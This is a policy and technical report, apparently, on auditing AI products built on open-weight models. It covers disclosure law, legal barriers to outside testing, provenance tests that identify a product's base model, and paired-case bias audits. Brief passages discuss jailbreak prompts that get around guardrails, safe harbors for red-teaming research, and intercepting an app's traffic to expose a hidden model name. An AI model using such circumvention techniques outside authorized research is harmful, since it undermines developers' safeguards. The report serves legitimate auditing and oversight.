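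| AI Act, Article 53 | Vendors: model information. Regulators: a technical file. Public: a training summary. Some open models are exempt from the first two | The model's developer supplies the information, so the vendor knows the model | The Commission can evaluate models | In force; older models have until August 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 25 and Annex IV | Vendors: help from suppliers. Regulators: the vendor's file | In effect yes, but only to regulators and assessors | Regulators | From December 2027, or August 2028 for regulated products |
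| Digital Services Act, Article 37 | Auditors: relevant data and premises. Public: an edited report | Not expressly | Appointed auditors | In force |
| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Regulators: data and explanations. Approved researchers: data | Not expressly; regulators can ask | Researchers can analyze data; no stated right to the model | In force |
| US housing law | Rejected applicants: their file. Plaintiffs: evidence through discovery | Only if a plaintiff asks in discovery | Plaintiffs, within limits set by the judge | In force |
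| US education law | Families: student records. Department of Education: school records | No | Only through discovery | In force |
| US criminal procedure | Defendants: favorable evidence, and in some courts details of the software | Depends on the court | Depends on the court | In force |
| California police-report law | Readers of the report: notice of AI use and the program's name | No, only the program | None | In force |
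| Colorado AI law | Deployers: intended uses, data categories and limits | Not expressly | None | From January 2027 |

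## Legal obstacles for outside inspectors

An inspector who has no legal right to documents or tests can still try to examine a product without the vendor's help. In the United States, trade secrecy, contracts, computer-access law, copyright and privacy law can each hinder this. Published weights remove most of these obstacles for the base model but few for the vendor's adaptation of it.

### Trade secrecy

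US law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A vendor's fine-tuned weights, instructions and scoring rule can all qualify. Federal law lets people work out a secret by studying a product they obtained lawfully. But the vendor can decline to explain how the product works, and a court may accept the refusal.

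The leading case is *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision on a secret risk score. The state said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. A program called COMPAS rated him a high risk, and a judge cited the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison, according to ABA Journal's *Judges can consider predictive data on risk of reoffending in limited circumstances*. The program's developer said he had not designed it for sentencing, according to Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). He would not disclose how it worked.

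According to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, Loomis objected that he could not contest the score's accuracy without examining the calculation, that the score described groups of people rather than him, and that it took gender into account. The court unanimously rejected all three objections. The trial judge had used the score only to support conclusions reached on other grounds, and would have imposed the same sentence without it. The court added that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his score. He could find a wrong conviction date that way, but he could not tell whether the formula gave too much weight to a correct one. Citron, in *(Un)Fairness of Risk Scores in Criminal Sentencing*, called the system a "trade-secret protected black box". Because the ruling relied on the judge's independent reasons, it is weaker support for secrecy when a score largely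 decides the outcome.

If the developer had built COMPAS on an open-weight model, Loomis's lawyers could have hired an expert to test that model, since published weights are no longer secret. The developer could still have withheld the fine-tuned weights and the scoring formula as trade secrets. In 2019, Idaho barred developers of pretrial risk scores from using trade secrecy to block a defendant's request for evidence.

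### Terms of service

The terms of online products often forbid automated queries, fake accounts and reverse engineering. In the leading case, *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, the data company hiQ had copied public LinkedIn profiles in bulk. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that this probably did not violate computer-access law, but later that year the trial court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ. An academic who did less commercial harm might owe much less, but a vendor can stop a study without suing. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political advertising.

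The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) records similar complaints from researchers about AI services. Companies can ban a researcher's email address, internet address and credit card. They can also change a model without notice during a test, block access to logits that used to be available, or refuse to disclose which model a product uses. The last three practices especially hinder attribution, which requires comparing a known base model with a stable product.

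Some contract terms restrict publishing test results. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids clauses in standard-form contracts that stop individual customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The act does not protect a hospital that negotiated its own contract and agreed to keep test results confidential.

None of this affects an inspector who runs a downloaded base model, because the inspector needs no account and the model cannot change during the study. But the vendor's terms still govern the finished product. To test the tenant-screening product, an outsider would need a landlord's account, and a landlord who lent one would probably breach the contract.

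### Open-weight licenses

For the base model, the inspector has to follow the developer's license instead. The table compares the terms for several widely used models.

| | Llama 3 and Llama 4 (Meta) | Gemma 3 (Google) | Gemma 4 (Google) and Qwen3 (Alibaba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| License | Meta's own | Google's own | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license |
| Studying, modifying and fine-tuning the model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
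| Publishing test results | No restriction | No restriction | No restriction |
| Banned uses | Include unlawful discrimination in housing, credit and employment | Include automated decisions that affect people's rights in areas such as housing and healthcare | None listed |
| Public notice naming the model | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Must a vendor publish its fine-tuned weights? | No | No | No |

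None of these licenses bans testing, but two could restrict some kinds of test. Google's policy for Gemma 3 forbids deliberately making the model violate the policy, and Meta's policy for Llama 4 forbids circumventing safety measures. Read literally, these clauses could cover an auditor who provokes discriminatory answers or fine-tunes the model to remove its refusals. Meta also does not license Llama 4 to people or companies based in the European Union, so an auditor there may use products built on Llama 4 but has no license to download the model itself.

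Apache 2.0 avoids these problems, but the public learns less because a vendor can use the model without any visible notice. Some other licenses require a notice only from large companies. One example is the license for Kimi K2.5, the Chinese open model that the coding model Composer 2 is built on. Licenses can also differ within a model family, so an inspector has to read the license for the exact model in use. Google, for example, released the first MedGemma under separate terms for health models.

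### Computer-access law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed authorized access. It also lets a company sue if a violation costs it at least $5,000. For years, researchers worried that breaking a website's terms of service could count as a crime.

In *Sandvig v. Barr*, academics planned a study much like a paired test. They wanted to create fake job seekers and employers on hiring websites, which the sites' terms forbade, to find out whether the sites' algorithms discriminated. In March 2020, a federal trial court in Washington, D.C., held that breaking a public website's terms is not a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution. Other courts need not follow the decision.

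The Supreme Court narrowed the act the next year in *Van Buren v. United States*. A Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a license plate in a police database he was entitled to use. By six votes to three, the court held that people exceed authorized access only if they enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, regardless of why they use the parts that are open. The court did not decide whether a contract can put part of a computer off limits or whether only a technical barrier can.

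Under a charging policy from the Department of Justice (2022), federal prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. This made a long-standing informal position official, according to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*. But Jenner & Block wrote in *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* that it was unclear how much the department's practice would change, and Wilson Sonsini warned in *DOJ Acknowledges Limits to the CFAA* (2022) that researchers might still face private lawsuits.

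The policy is also limited to security flaws, and a racial gap in tenant scores is usually not one. HackerOne runs programs through which companies invite outsiders to report flaws. In April 2024, its *Request to Develop a Charging Policy under the CFAA* asked the Justice Department to consider also protecting research on AI "trustworthiness", which includes tests for discrimination, inaccuracy and other harmful output.

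An inspector who runs a base model on their own computer does not access anyone else's, so the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is no obstacle. Testing the product on the vendor's servers carries some risk. After *Van Buren*, that risk is fairly low for someone who submits test cases through a valid account, and much higher for someone who bypasses a login or returns after the vendor has revoked access.

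### Copyright and technical locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act bans bypassing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. The ban can apply even if the intended use of the work is lawful. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the Copyright Office's advice.

In the round that ended in October 2024, researchers requested an exemption to study bias and other faults in AI systems. NTIA's *Advancing Innovation in a Software-Enabled World* records the agency's support for the research. An app developers' association called the request too broad, and the bodies that license the encryption on DVDs and Blu-ray discs feared the exemption would cover disc players that contain AI. A coalition of copyright owners objected that the researchers had not identified any digital lock they needed to bypass.

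The U.S. Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright, but recommended denial because section 1201 was not what stood in the researchers' way. It examined three kinds of barrier:

- **Accounts.** A login is a real lock. However, most trial courts have held that someone who uses valid credentials has not bypassed it, even if the use breaks the service's terms.
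- **Rate limits.** A cap on how often a user can send requests does not work like a lock, and a researcher who slows down to stay under the cap is complying with it.
- **Guardrails.** Filters, hidden instructions and safety training do not control access, since countless prompts get past them. Using a "jailbreak" prompt, which is worded to get around a model's restrictions, did not appear to be circumvention either.

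IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) quotes Suzy Wilson of the Copyright Office, who said the denial was not a judgment on the research itself. Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomes the reasoning because it gives researchers an answer to legal threats over common methods. But it cautions that researchers still have no exemption and that breaking encryption for non-security purposes probably remains illegal.

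Encryption matters most when inspecting the vendor's adaptation, since openly published weights are not encrypted. Suppose a vendor installs its product on a hospital's own server with the fine-tuned weights encrypted. An auditor who decrypted them without permission, to compare them with the base model, would be bypassing an access control. An existing exemption protects good-faith security research, but it may not cover a bias audit.

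The U.S. Copyright Office has grouped the requests for new or expanded exemptions in the next round into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters' evidence is due on December 7, 2026, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. The office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which it will consider afresh. Its *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026) lists security research among the renewal requests. Any new exemption would take effect in October 2027 at the earliest.

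### Privacy law

An auditor who wants to know how a product treats real people needs their records. Under the HIPAA health privacy rules, a hospital generally needs a patient's permission, or a waiver from a review board, to give identifiable records to a researcher. It can share records more freely after removing identifying details, but these are hard to remove from doctors' notes. The hospital can also hire an auditor to review its operations under a contract that protects the data. A similar law for schools, FERPA, lets them share pupils' records without consent for some studies done on the schools' behalf. An auditor whom the hospital or school has not invited cannot use either of these arrangements.

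Even in a lawsuit, removing names may not be enough to obtain patient records. In *Northwestern Memorial Hospital v. Ashcroft* (2004), the Justice Department demanded the records of 45 abortion patients and was willing to accept them without the patients' identities. A federal appeals court upheld the hospital's refusal, partly because other details could have identified the patients. These records were unusually sensitive, so a court might well treat a request for sepsis alerts differently.

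Most court records are public, but a compilation of them can be private. In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the Supreme Court let the FBI withhold a person's compiled criminal record from journalists, even though courthouses held many of the individual entries. Credit reporting law also restricts who can obtain a tenant-screening report on someone else.

Open weights partly solve the problem for the base model. An inspector can test it on invented patient or tenant records, and a hospital can run it on real records without sending them to an outside company. Inspectors still cannot see the vendor's logs and training records. Privacy law may also give the vendor another reason to withhold its fine-tuned weights, since a model can memorize parts of the records it was trained on.

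### Safe harbors for researchers

Many researchers want companies to promise not to punish good-faith testing. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbor, a company would not sue over public-interest research that follows established practices for reporting security flaws. Under a technical safe harbor, it would not close the researchers' accounts. The second is needed because a researcher protected from lawsuits can still lose access. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that a company not be the sole judge of good faith, as Meta and Anthropic then were under their own policies. They suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers.

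HPC and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Letter* (2024) cited the many signatures on an open letter as evidence that legal uncertainty was discouraging research. HPC is the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group that campaigns for legal protection for security researchers. The signatures are good evidence of worry, but not of how many studies researchers abandoned.

Opponents of the copyright exemption argued that it was too early to write such rules and that policymakers should write them through legislation. That objection does not apply to voluntary promises. A more serious objection is that a company can't easily tell from its logs whether someone seeking dangerous instructions is a researcher or a criminal. Vetting researchers in advance would help, though it favors people at established institutions. The risk is much smaller for bias audits, which rarely involve dangerous requests.

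Developers have since opened narrower programs. In 2024, Anthropic began inviting selected researchers to look for jailbreaks that work across many dangerous topics. In 2025, OpenAI ran a program on biological risks for vetted applicants who signed confidentiality agreements. Neither program was designed to study discrimination. In January 2026, HackerOne published a standard safe harbor for AI research that any company can adopt. It covers systems the adopting company controls.

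A safe harbor from the base model's developer does little to protect someone inspecting a product built on open weights. The inspector can already test the base model on their own computer, and the developer's promise does not bind the product's vendor. The vendor would have to make its own promise, and it has less reason to do so than a developer that wants help finding jailbreaks.

### Contract as a remedy

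A buyer can remove several of these obstacles before signing a contract. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) argues that the leaders who choose, deploy and monitor a hospital's AI tools have the most direct leverage over whether those tools narrow or widen racial disparities. One of the four imperatives is to demand transparency from vendors, and the paper includes sample contract clauses and a pre-purchase checklist. The advice is timely because the federal disclosure rule for predictive tools ends this month.

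*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* recommends that health systems' contracts require notice of important changes, access to version histories and logs, and audits by qualified independent reviewers. It does not consider unrestricted access to source code necessary. *Governing Evidence in Contentious Times* adds tests of performance across population groups and an explicit right to withdraw a system that fails. A hospital, school district or court could adapt this advice to find out what the base model contributes:

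| Subject | What the vendor would agree to |
|---|---|
| Base model | Name the model, its exact version and its license |
| Changes | Give notice before changing the base model, fine-tuned weights, instructions or decision rule, and keep the old version available for comparison |
| Testing | Let the buyer or an independent auditor submit invented cases and publish the results |
| Comparison | Run the same cases through the original base model with the same instructions, and hand over both sets of scores |
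| Records | Keep logs and provide test results for each relevant group |
| Exit | Let the buyer pause the product, return to an earlier version or end the contract |

The comparison clause is the most useful for attribution, and it is easiest to carry out when the base model is open. The vendor needs no permission from the model's developer, and the buyer can download the same model and check the vendor's figures. With a closed model, the developer may retire the relevant version or forbid the vendor from sharing test results.

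Each kind of buyer may need additional terms. A school district can insist on a test account with invented pupils to avoid using real records. A court can require the vendor to let defendants' experts examine the product under a confidentiality order, which would have addressed much of Loomis's complaint. Hospitals may want to settle who investigates an error and who pays for it. Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the American Medical Association wants developers and healthcare organizations to share responsibility with physicians.

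These clauses depend on the vendor needing the sale. An executive told Digital Health Insights that buyers greatly influence what the industry produces, but that poorer health systems often have to accept tools as they are because they lack technical staff. A large hospital chain can make disclosure a condition of a contract worth millions, while a rural clinic may have to accept the standard terms. Runquist therefore proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and those that serve mainly poor patients.

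Small buyers can also negotiate together. US school districts already do this for pupil privacy. Under a standard agreement from the Student Data Privacy Consortium, a vendor that has accepted one district's terms can offer the same terms to others. Districts could include a right to test in such an agreement.

Even a buyer with a right to test may not use it. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites one survey in which 51.4 percent of hospitals had no procedure for assessing bias, and another in which hospitals used models from their records vendor but only 44 percent checked for bias locally. A hospital that lacks the staff to test could negotiate a contract clause requiring the vendor to pay for an independent auditor, if it has enough bargaining power.

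## Identifying the model behind a product

To test a product's base model, an inspector has to know which model to download, and some vendors do not name it. On March 19, 2026, Cursor, a US company that makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model, Composer 2. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* credited the model's quality to the company's "first continued pretraining run", meaning further general training of an existing model, but did not mention whose model Cursor had started from.

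A developer who goes by Fynn identified the model behind Cursor's Composer 2 within hours, according to VentureBeat. Fynn sent the editor's traffic through a program that recorded each request, and found the name "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast" in one of them. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed the connection, and eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) quotes co-founder Aman Sanger admitting that it was "a miss to not mention the Kimi base". In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through a hosting company under an authorized commercial partnership.

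The case comes from outside the five sectors, and the discovery depended on a leaked name. Cursor had blocked this kind of interception with its previous model and soon blocked it again. If Cursor had given the model a neutral name, Fynn's recording would have revealed nothing about Kimi. The invented tenant-screening product may leave even less to intercept, because a landlord's computer sends applications to the vendor and receives only scores. An inspector then has to infer the base model from how the product behaves.

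Composer 2 would be a hard case for such an inference. Rush later named Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base in *A technical report on Composer 2*. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor's engineers trained the model's 1.04 trillion weights further on mostly code, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Cursor said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing power. Cursor's own training therefore used about three times as much as Moonshot's, far above the European Commission's one-third threshold for counting as the developer of a new model. Most vendors change their base model much less, and researchers have mainly tested identification methods on these lighter changes.

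### How a provenance test works

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, developed a test that requires only the ability to send prompts and read the answers. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes a model only slightly, so a fine-tuned model tends to continue a sentence the way its parent does. The test has five steps:

1. The tester draws a random set of short, unfinished sentences that could continue in many ways. "To be or not to" would be useless, since almost any model continues it with "be".
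2. The tester sends these prompts to the suspect model and to the candidate parent, and records the most likely next token from each. The similarity μ is the share of prompts on which the two tokens match.
3. The tester repeats this with several control models, which are comparable to the candidate but certainly not ancestors of the suspect. Each control i has its own similarity to the suspect, μ_i.
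4. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect is no more similar to the candidate than to that control, or μ ≤ μ_i. A standard z-test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if there were no real difference.
5. The tester declares a match only after rejecting the null hypothesis for every control. With m controls, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05/m, the next 0.05/(m − 1), and so on. This adjustment, the Holm correction, keeps the overall risk of a false alarm from random variation at 5 percent.

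The controls are necessary because no fixed level of agreement proves that one model was derived from another. Two unrelated models may agree on half the prompts if both write fluent English, and heavy fine-tuning can make a model agree with its own base model on fewer than half.

Nikolić and colleagues evaluated the test on more than 600 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The models had between 30 million and 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 percent of the declared matches were correct (precision), and the test found 80 to 90 percent of the true parent-child pairs (recall). When the tester began with one suspected parent instead of a list, precision was close to 100 percent.

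Using more prompts raised recall but lowered precision, because a larger sample can pick up small similarities, including some between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55 percent among general-purpose models and below 10 percent in a more varied collection that included medical and coding models. An inspector of a hospital product should therefore include other medical models among the controls. Otherwise, ordinary medical phrasing could be mistaken for evidence that two models are related.

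### An invented match

Suppose an inspector can send free-form prompts to the model inside the tenant-screening product. The suspect model matches the candidate on 620 of 1,000 next words, and the best unrelated control matches on 480. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the gap in standard errors is:

z = (0.620 − 0.480) / √(0.620 × 0.380 / 1,000 + 0.480 × 0.520 / 1,000) = 0.140 / 0.0220 ≈ 6.4

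Random variation would produce a gap this large about once in ten billion tries, so the result easily passes the Holm correction.

Both models received the same prompts, so the samples are not independent. A paired calculation uses only the prompts on which exactly one of the two models matched the suspect. If both matched on 420 prompts, then the candidate alone matched on 200 and the control alone on 60. Their difference (140) divided by the square root of their sum (260) is about 8.7. In this case, the simpler calculation understated the strength of the evidence.

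Both calculations rule out luck in the choice of prompts, but neither shows why the models agree. The vendor might have used distillation, which trains one model on another's answers. Without distillation, a model the vendor built from scratch might, like the control, have matched the candidate on 480 prompts. If training on the candidate's answers led it to give the candidate's word on 140 of the other 520, it would match on 620 prompts even though it inherited none of the candidate's weights.

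A shared training source could have the same effect. If the vendor and the candidate's developer trained on the same large archive of court opinions, and the control's developer did not, the vendor's model and the candidate might agree on many legal phrases. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites research showing that shared training data gives models similar default answers. Nikolić and colleagues also warn that two independently developed medical models may resemble each other because they do similar work.

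The inspector can test these explanations with controls that fit them, such as a model that someone else distilled from the candidate or one trained on the same court opinions. If such a control matches the suspect on 615 prompts, the original gap is no longer good evidence that the suspect descends from the candidate.

### Added instructions and multiple ancestors

A vendor's instructions or chat template (the standard formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the model) can change the model's next word even if the weights stay the same. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions to try to avoid this problem, because the choice among four answers depends less on wording.

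Stemma starts with 3,000 public exam questions and selects 40 on which the candidate model gives a distinctive wrong answer. Correct answers are poor evidence because capable models share them. The candidate must favor the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, by a clear margin on average, and an unrelated model must seldom choose it. The tester then asks the suspect each question with the options in four different orders and counts how many of the 160 replies repeat the candidate's wrong answers. Selecting the questions requires the candidate's logits, which anyone can compute from published weights, but testing the suspect requires only its text replies.

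Zhang and colleagues tested Stemma on 56 public models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. It identified 87.8 percent of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 percent of unrelated ones. Its AUC, the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, was 0.967, where 0.5 is chance. In a separate test with added instructions, retrieved documents and different randomness settings, the AUC was 0.995.

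The main benchmark included fine-tuned, merged, compressed and distilled models. Merging combines the weights of several models, and compression, also called quantization, stores each weight with fewer bits. Zhang and colleagues pooled these results, so a high overall score could hide weaker performance on one type of change. The distilled models had started from their family's own weights before learning from the answers of a stronger "teacher" model, so the results do not show whether Stemma would mistake a teacher for an ancestor.

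When Zhang and colleagues ran Nikolić and colleagues' test on the same models, its AUC was only 0.556 with the usual chat templates. With plain prompts for every model, its AUC was 0.988, slightly above Stemma's 0.965, although Stemma found more related pairs at a 1 percent false alarm rate. The 0.556 may understate how well the full test works with chat templates, because Zhang and colleagues used only the rate of agreement as the score and left out the comparison with controls.

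A product can also have more than one ancestor. For example, a hospital tool built on MedGemma 2 also descends from Gemma 4. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that returns a set of likely ancestors instead of a single parent. The method tests whether all the candidates are equally similar to the product's model. If one is significantly more similar, the tester moves it into the set and repeats the test on the rest. The process stops when no candidate stands out, which can happen on the first test and leave the set empty.

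Given enough prompts, the method is meant to return a set that includes every true ancestor among the candidates at least 95 percent of the time. In trials with two true ancestors among 50 candidates, the set contained both 96 percent of the time and held 2.1 models on average. However, the proof defines true ancestors as the candidates closest to the suspect, so it guarantees nothing about actual ancestry when a distilled model is closer to its teacher than to its parent. The guarantee also limits only how often ancestors are missed, so the set may include unrelated models.

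Qiu and colleagues built their benchmark from chains of fine-tuned models, 455 in all, each with at most 3 billion weights. Similarity weakened with each generation. Over two generations, comparing the meaning of the answers worked better than comparing their exact words. Models from the same family sometimes looked like ancestors when they were not.

| | Nikolić and colleagues | Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | Provenance set (Qiu and colleagues) |
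|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the candidate | Prompts and answers | Logits | Prompts and answers |
| Access to the suspect | Next word for about 3,000 prompts, or 500 carefully chosen ones | Text answers to 40 questions in four orders, after 100 trial questions | Next word for up to 100,000 prompts |
| Fine-tuning | Found 80 to 90 percent of parent-child pairs | Part of the pooled 87.8 percent | Found both ancestors in 96 percent of trials |
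| Merging and compression | No separate figures | Part of the pooled 87.8 percent | Not in the benchmark |
| Added instructions and other deployment changes | AUC 0.570, without controls, in the Stemma researchers' trial | AUC 0.995 | Not tested |

All three methods require a suspect that answers arbitrary prompts. The screening product accepts only rental applications, and Axon's Draft One works from body-camera recordings, so an outsider cannot ask either one exam questions. Either vendor could let an auditor prompt the model directly, or a court or regulator could order it to. None of the researchers tested a vendor that was trying to hide its base model. Such a vendor could train its model to answer Stemma's public exam questions differently.

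An inspector who obtains the vendor's fine-tuned weights can compare that model directly with the suspected foundation model. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) describes a white-box fingerprint whose similarity score stayed close to 1 for every fine-tuned model tested, while scores from two methods that compare weights fell clearly for some of those models. A high score is evidence of descent only if unrelated models score much lower, so this method also needs controls.

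### Checking a hosted model against the published weights

Even if the vendor names the base model, the product may not run the published version. Many companies rent open models from hosting services, which can save money by compressing the weights or sending some requests to a cheaper model. *One Token Is Enough* cites an earlier audit in which a third of the hosted Llama services deviated from the reference weights.

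Small deviations can affect people. If compression widened the gap between the rental applicant's two logits from 0.8 to 0.85, the score would rise from 69 to 70 and the "high risk" label would disappear. An inspector who tested the uncompressed download would reach the wrong conclusion about that applicant.

Comparing a few answers by eye does not work, because hosts legitimately use different settings for randomness and repetition, and some add instructions of their own. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test designed to allow for this. The auditor runs the published weights locally and measures how improbable each of the service's replies is under them:

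z = Σ(s_t − H_t) / √(Σσ_t²)

Here s_t is the surprisal of token t, which is higher for less probable tokens. H_t and σ_t² are the average and variance of the surprisal the published model would produce at that point. If a 30-token reply has a total surprisal of 42, and the expected total is 24 with a standard deviation of 5, then z is 3.6.

A host's settings tend to shift the z-scores of all replies together, so the auditor first adjusts the assumed level of randomness until the scores center on zero. A substitute model produces individual replies that remain improbable after this adjustment. The auditor counts the replies with z-scores above 3 and compares the count with a limit calibrated on local copies of the model under 16 to 19 honest configurations.

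The researchers tried API-TAIL on 26 apparently honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it, two open-weight models. With 200 requests, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for any service. They also simulated hosts that sent 10 percent of requests to another model. In 13 of 16 such setups, the test caught the substitution at least 69 percent of the time. Two earlier tests, calibrated to tolerate the same honest settings, caught none of the substitutions they faced. But API-TAIL never detected a 10 percent share of replies from the previous Qwen release when those replies came from the developer's own platform under ordinary user settings.

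This kind of check requires open weights because the auditor has to compute the probabilities locally. It works for vendors that add instructions or documents but leave the weights unchanged. Vendors that have fine-tuned the model are no longer claiming to run the published version.

Compression can be harder to detect because the underlying model is the same. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) tested a service that secretly answered some requests with a 4-bit version of a model instead of the 16-bit original. Detection depended on the model and the type of prompt, but suitable prompts made the compressed version recognizable, more so in larger models. An auditor needs roughly ln(1/δ)/(εq) requests, where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε is the share of requests that go to the compressed version, and q is the chance that one of its replies reveals it. For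 example, if δ is 5 percent, ε is 10 percent and q is 20 percent, the auditor needs about 150 requests.

A host or vendor can also update a model during an inspection. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to monitor for this by repeatedly requesting a single token and tracking the average log probabilities that the service reports. The method could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It also works on closed models, as long as the service reveals log probabilities.

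A detected change does not prove that anyone altered the weights. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that new graphics chips, different software versions or requests sent to a misconfigured server can also affect outputs. An inspector comparing scores for different groups should still run a change-detection check before and after the comparison. If the check detects a change, the inspector should repeat the comparison, because the two groups' scores may have come from different systems.

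### What an inspector can claim

Nikolić and colleagues point out that a false match might lead a company to open an investigation, take legal action or retrain a product. A false match could also lead a civil rights group to spend months studying the wrong model, or to publicly accuse a vendor of breaching a license it never needed.

False matches become more likely as an inspector tests more candidates. Suppose an inspector uses Stemma to compare a product with 100 open models, exactly one of which is the parent. At the published rates, the inspector has an 88 percent chance of finding the parent and should expect about one false match among the other 99. A match from this search is therefore about as likely to be wrong as right. A match is much stronger evidence if the inspector already had a reason to suspect that model, such as a license notice or a leaked name.

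In the invented example, the inspector could report that the product's model agreed with the candidate significantly more often than with any of the controls, and that this is consistent with descent from the candidate or a close relative. The inspector should name the controls and state how many candidates were tried. The inspector should not claim on this evidence alone that the vendor used the candidate's weights or broke a license, or that the candidate caused any unfair score. Zhang and colleagues warn against using Stemma scores as the sole basis for attribution or enforcement, and recommend weighing them with documentation, licenses and development records. The inspector can also ask the vendor directly, as Cursor's users did.

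A negative result supports even less, because the parent model may not have been among the candidates, or the vendor may have retrained it so heavily that the resemblance faded. The largest model in these three provenance studies had 14 billion weights, so failing to match a model as large and heavily retrained as Composer 2 would be weak evidence that its vendor built it from scratch.

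## Testing the whole system with paired cases

After identifying a product's base model, an inspector can first use a paired test to determine whether the product treats anyone unfairly. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (2026) calls this method, which is older than AI, the canonical one in fair-housing enforcement. Two testers who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as race, approach the same landlord or agent, and systematic differences in treatment count as evidence of discrimination.

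### Building the pairs

To test the invented tenant-screening product, the inspector collects a varied set of rental applications, copies each one, changes one attribute in the copy and submits both versions. Applications that score near the cutoff of 70 are the most informative, because a small shift in score can change their label but not a very strong applicant's. Testing only borderline cases would exaggerate the gap for ordinary applicants, so the inspector should include both borderline and ordinary applications and report their results separately.

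The two groups must have the same applications. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) nearly got this wrong while auditing five models on hiring, lending and medical triage, as they describe in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. In one side experiment, Black and White names were on applications of different quality, and an apparent effect of 0.32 shrank to 0.01 once they compared the names on the same applications. The inspector should also submit each copy separately, since a candidate's place in a list can affect a ranking as much as the candidate's name.

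The screening product's search tool looks up the applicant's name, so changing the name also changes the court records it returns. *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) avoided a similar problem in simulated medical cases by keeping each test result the same however the patient was described. A vendor could give the inspector a test account with fixed court records, which would isolate the model and the scoring rule. Testing with the live search would cover the whole product, including any tendency to match people who have common surnames with strangers' debts.

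### Choosing the signal

An application can reveal race through an explicit statement, a name, a dialect or an address, and the result of a paired test depends on which signal it uses. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested three models with 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice, signaling the user's race by stating it, by a first name, by dialect or through an earlier conversation. With the same type of signal, the models' answers shifted in nearly the same way for Black and White users (a correlation of 0.98). The shifts were much less similar when different signals were used for the same group (0.66). In GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the racial gap depended on the signal.

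An inspector who varies only names can report only how the system responds to names. The most useful signal to test is one that appears in the product's real inputs. For example, a rental application contains a name and an address but little dialect, while an essay-grading tool receives pages of a student's own prose, where dialect is more likely to appear.

Paired cases that use names to represent groups need more than one name per group. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, used two names for each group in one part of their audit. Google's Gemma 3 appeared to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men, but nearly all of the difference came from one of the two White men's names. On a scale of 0 to 10, the other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher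 than Todd Walsh's.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose the inspector submits 1,000 pairs of rental applications, each with one Black-associated and one White-associated name, and gets these results:

| | White-associated name: no label | White-associated name: "high risk" |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-associated name: no label** | 700 | 18 |
| **Black-associated name: "high risk"** | 42 | 240 |

The product gave different answers in 60 pairs, of which 42 favored the White-associated name and 18 the Black-associated one. It labeled 28.2 percent of the applications with Black-associated names "high risk" and 25.8 percent of the others, a gap of 2.4 percentage points. With n pairs, of which b favor one group and c the other, the gap and its standard error are:

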